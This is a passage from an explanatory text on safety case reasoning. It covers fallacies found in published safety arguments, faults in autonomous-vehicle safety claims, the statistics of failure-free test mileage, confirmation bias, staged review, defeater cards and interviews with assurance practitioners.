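The missing trailers matter most. If loaded trailers without brakes quadruple the total weight, the tug needs four times the distance to stop with the same braking force, or 16 metres. If it detects people at 10 metres, it would then hit them despite having detected them. Stopping distance varies with the square of speed, so at 10 km/h the loaded tug would stop in about 7 metres, leaving about 3 metres for the delay before the brakes act.

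### Fallacies in three published safety cases

A fallacy is a step in reasoning that may look convincing but does not support its conclusion. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for fallacies in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers reviewed each argument independently, then agreed on a combined list of fallacies.

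| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical spacing between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management for the whole of European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In the aircraft spacing case, 16 of the 29 fallacies were uses of evidence that did not bear on the claim. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Four statements supported it, but three of them said only that someone had specified parts of the training. Fifteen of these 16 fallacies came from one repeated inference, and counting it once would cut the total from 29 to 15. A pattern with a bad step in a repeated branch would multiply the fault in the same way.

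The argument in the airspace case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. It left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The functional decomposition pattern requires a claim about such interactions, so using it might have prompted the writers to consider them.

The two reviewers often disagreed. They shared only four findings in the aircraft spacing case, all about irrelevant evidence, and none of the other 13 fallacies appeared on both lists. Working alone, reviewer A would have missed 48 per cent of the combined list and reviewer B 38 per cent. The lists differed partly because A stopped marking repeats. A also had more training in logic.

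These counts do not show how common fallacies are in safety cases generally, because the sample was small and not random, and two of the three cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues also judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

They used the results and five general lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers. One is arguing from ignorance, such as claiming that a hazard log is complete because nobody has evidence of other hazards. The same claim is reasonable if the developer cites a thorough search that found no others. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it. Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE Systems withheld information about the Nimrod makes that assumption doubtful.

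They planned trials to test whether the list helps reviewers, but had not yet run them. An earlier report of the same title by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005) demonstrated the list on the same three safety cases, so it is not an independent test. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, suggest using software to help reviewers, because manual review takes a lot of work and expensive expertise.

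### "Proven in use" and other faults in autonomy arguments

In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Kane, Black and Koopman collected lessons from sound and faulty arguments they had seen, mainly for autonomous road vehicles. They published excerpts as short articles, including *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* and *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (all 2019).

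One common pattern is "proven in use", which argues that a component is reliable because it has rarely failed over many hours of service. The argument holds only if the new use is similar to the old one. Engineers reused an inertial navigation system from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 on this basis, and the reuse contributed to the loss of flight 501. They had kept software that Ariane 5 did not need in flight, to avoid qualifying the component again.

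The service record must also be complete. People often do not report a minor failure that a backup handled. If designers then remove the backup because the record shows no accidents, they may be removing what prevented accidents.

A driverless car under test often has a human safety driver as backup. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Latronico, 2019) treats the car and the safety driver as a single system, whose failure rate depends on both. If the software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver corrected 999 out of 1,000, the car would crash about once in 10 million miles, so a million miles without a crash would be unsurprising. Without the driver, it would crash about a thousand times as often.

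Kane and colleagues describe several other faults:

- **The wrong standard.** American federal vehicle safety standards mainly cover mechanical and electrical matters, so complying with them does not show that the software is safe.
- **The missing driver.** ISO 26262 lets engineers accept lower integrity for a part if a driver could control its failure, for instance by pressing harder when the brakes lose power assistance. An autonomous car has to do this itself, and its developers may not know which of the driver's abilities the original engineers relied on.
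- **The overridden checker.** Developers argue that a simple checker will block unsafe commands from complex driving software, but then allow the driving software to override the checker.
- **The "small" change.** Developers reuse old test results because they changed only a little code, although one bad line can cause a catastrophe.
- **The familiar simulation.** Developers fix faults until the car passes a set of simulated scenarios. This shows only that the car is free of the faults those scenarios can reveal.

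Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, raises the related question of who or what takes over when an autonomous system leaves the environment its safety case covers. The tug's maker would have to say who or what takes over when the tug encounters ice.

### How much failure-free driving can show

Relying on road testing is a fault that readers can check with arithmetic. If a car has fatal crashes at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without one is e^(−*rN*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when *rN* is about 3. Driving *N* miles without a fatal crash therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*N*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

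In 2016, American roads had 1.18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one per 85 million. Suppose a company's cars drive 10 million miles without a death. That evidence supports a rate below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 25 times the human rate. To show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the company would need more miles, and each death would increase the number needed.

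| Deaths during testing | Miles needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 255 million |
| 1 | 403 million |
| 2 | 535 million |

A hundred cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 51 years to cover 255 million miles, while five thousand would take about a year. Even a car exactly as safe as the human average would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. To have an even chance, it would need to be more than four times as safe.

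Companies usually keep fixing the software as they test, and Kane and colleagues consider it generally wrong to count miles driven before the last change that could affect safety. Fixing each problem as it appears may not help much. If 10,000 different rare situations each caused a crash once in 100 million miles, together they would cause one every 10,000 miles, and fixing a hundred of them would reduce the crash rate by only 1 per cent.

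The calculation also assumes that the test miles are typical and that failures are independent. Cars in a fleet share the same software, so an unusual Halloween costume could confuse many of them on the same night. A developer who relies on road testing needs evidence for both assumptions as well as for the mileage.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to believe it. Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that a required process avoids the problem because the developer does not choose what to show the regulator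 and cannot leave out negative evidence.

In the same discussion, Andrew Rae also described Leveson's concern that regulators who read a safety case may adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of challenging it. Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve work on civil aircraft under the American system do not suffer badly from the same bias.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. A required process removes some of the developer's discretion, but people still identify the hazards, choose the test cases and interpret ambiguous results, and bias could affect each of these.

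*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that Leveson identifies real limitations but does not show that safety cases fail. It adds that published North Sea data do not support one of Leveson's boldest claims. Those data cannot settle the question of bias, because the offshore industry also changed in other ways.

Defenders of safety cases suggest three main remedies, the first of which is independent review. Matthew Squair wanted "pitiless non-advocate reviews" and would have had even more faith in a case that argued why the system was unsafe. The second is to record counter-arguments as the case develops. The third is to use patterns that start from hazards, so that authors must describe what could go wrong before arguing that it will not.

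Hawkins combines all three in a six-stage method. The safety case author develops one level of the argument about risk, then looks for challenges and deals with them before writing the next level. Independent reviewers examine the case once it is ready, possibly several times, and the last stage covers updates when the system or its use changes. In the example, an insulin pump has three hazards: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. A challenger could ask why the list omits electric shock, before anyone has spent months supporting the three claims.

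No published experiment appears to have measured whether any of these remedies reduces confirmation bias. Greenwell and colleagues showed that reviewers can find faults, but that two reviewers may find different ones. The York case studies suggest that patterns based on hazards reveal omissions, although they had no comparison group. The evidence for recording counter-arguments comes mainly from practitioners' experience. One practitioner told Diemert and colleagues that a first attempt at this revealed about 25 problems that the company's earlier safety cases had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. A fresh review of any kind might have found some of these problems.

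### Reviewing an argument in stages

The GSN standard maintained by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group includes a review process that Kelly published in 2007. Its four stages correspond to the criteria that Yu and colleagues gave to language models. A reviewer of the original tug argument might work through them like this:

1. **Understand the argument.** The reviewer identifies the top claim and traces how the hazard claims and test reports support it.
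2. **Check the structure.** The reviewer looks for loops, unfilled placeholders and claims with nothing beneath them. The tug's argument passes.
3. **Check that it is fully expressed.** The reviewer asks what "its operating environment" means and sends the argument back for a definition.
4. **Challenge the reasoning.** The reviewer asks whether the tests used loaded trailers, what stops the tug if its computer fails, and which hazards are missing.

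The order saves effort, because there is little point in challenging a claim that nobody can interpret. But three of the tug's four faults appear only at the last stage, which depends most on knowledge of the equipment, so a reviewer who ran out of time after checking the diagram would miss them.

Holloway and Wasson's iTest method makes the last stage more systematic. According to Diemert and colleagues, the reviewer isolates each step of the argument and asks whether its form is proper, whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether they justify accepting the conclusion.

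### Defeaters and defeater cards

Reviewers and authors can record their doubts as defeaters. Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a report that the tug hit a worker. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the support establishes the claim. The missing trailers are an example, because the tests do not show that the tug can stop in time with a load, even though it might. Developers can answer a defeater with further argument or evidence, or by changing the system.

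Experts disagree about whether answering a defeater adds some extra confidence or only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised the doubt. On the first view, a case that has answered eight of ten defeaters might score "8 out of 10". An author can easily inflate such a score by rewording ordinary claims as doubts and then answering them. The score also depends on which doubts people thought of, and practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that they had no clear rule for when to stop looking.

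Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each defeater. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria, such as stating who raised the doubt, what it assumes and what risk remains after a fix. The card organises these under six questions:

- What claim or evidence does the defeater challenge?
- Why does it matter?
- Who raised it, and with what expertise?
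- When does it arise?
- Where in the system or its environment does it apply?
- How will the team monitor or fix it, and what risk will remain?

In one example, the claim is that a small drone flying beyond its operator's sight reliably detects nearby aircraft and other airborne hazards by combining radar, cameras and radio signals. The defeater is that the sensors can disagree, for instance because of radar clutter, making the drone switch between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The safety argument rested on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable, but according to the card, badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors.

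The proposed fix is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This would reduce glare but not radar clutter or bad calibration. The card also describes evasive manoeuvres delayed by more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a 2-second limit, which does not follow from those figures alone. A reviewer can spot both problems because the card places the doubt, the evidence and the fix side by side.

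Gohar and colleagues recommend starting with systems that change often and have separate development and maintenance teams, since a maintainer may not know why a colleague raised a doubt years earlier. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. They tried the cards on the drone and on a DNA-based circuit, and published twelve more as examples, but have yet to study them with users.

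### How practitioners judge confidence

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who had worked on real assurance cases for an average of 16 years. All 19 used some form of review to judge confidence. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, often based on a standard such as UL 4600. Five described a more careful review that examines each step of the reasoning. One participant thought people trust peer review too much, which is consistent with the small overlap between Greenwell's two reviewers.

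Only two had used a numerical method on a real system, although another thirteen knew of such methods. These are formal methods for calculating confidence in an argument, not mathematical proofs about software. Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of them, and only one had a clearly positive one. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers might trust it. The participants gave these main barriers to assessing confidence, some of which apply to reviews and defeaters as well:

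| Barrier | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Extra work | 13 |
| Inadequate guidance | 12 |
| Difficulty interpreting the result | 10 |
| Subjective judgements | 9 |
| Doubt about whether the assessment itself is trustworthy | 9 |
| Immature methods | 8 |
| Poor safety culture | 7 |

The extra work can be considerable. One method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. A case with 300 bottom claims and 200 higher ones would need 1,800 numbers, and someone would have to defend each of them. Even then, as Diemert and colleagues point out, it would be unclear whether a result of 0.82 or 0.87 was high enough to put the system into service. Given the doubts Graydon and Holloway raised, the practitioners' distrust is reasonable.

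Seventeen of the practitioners had seen confidence assessment benefit a project, and sixteen thought it should be mandatory or recommended. Fourteen had used the results to communicate with managers, customers or other stakeholders, but only six had used them to help decide whether to deploy the system. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the figures may not represent the whole field.
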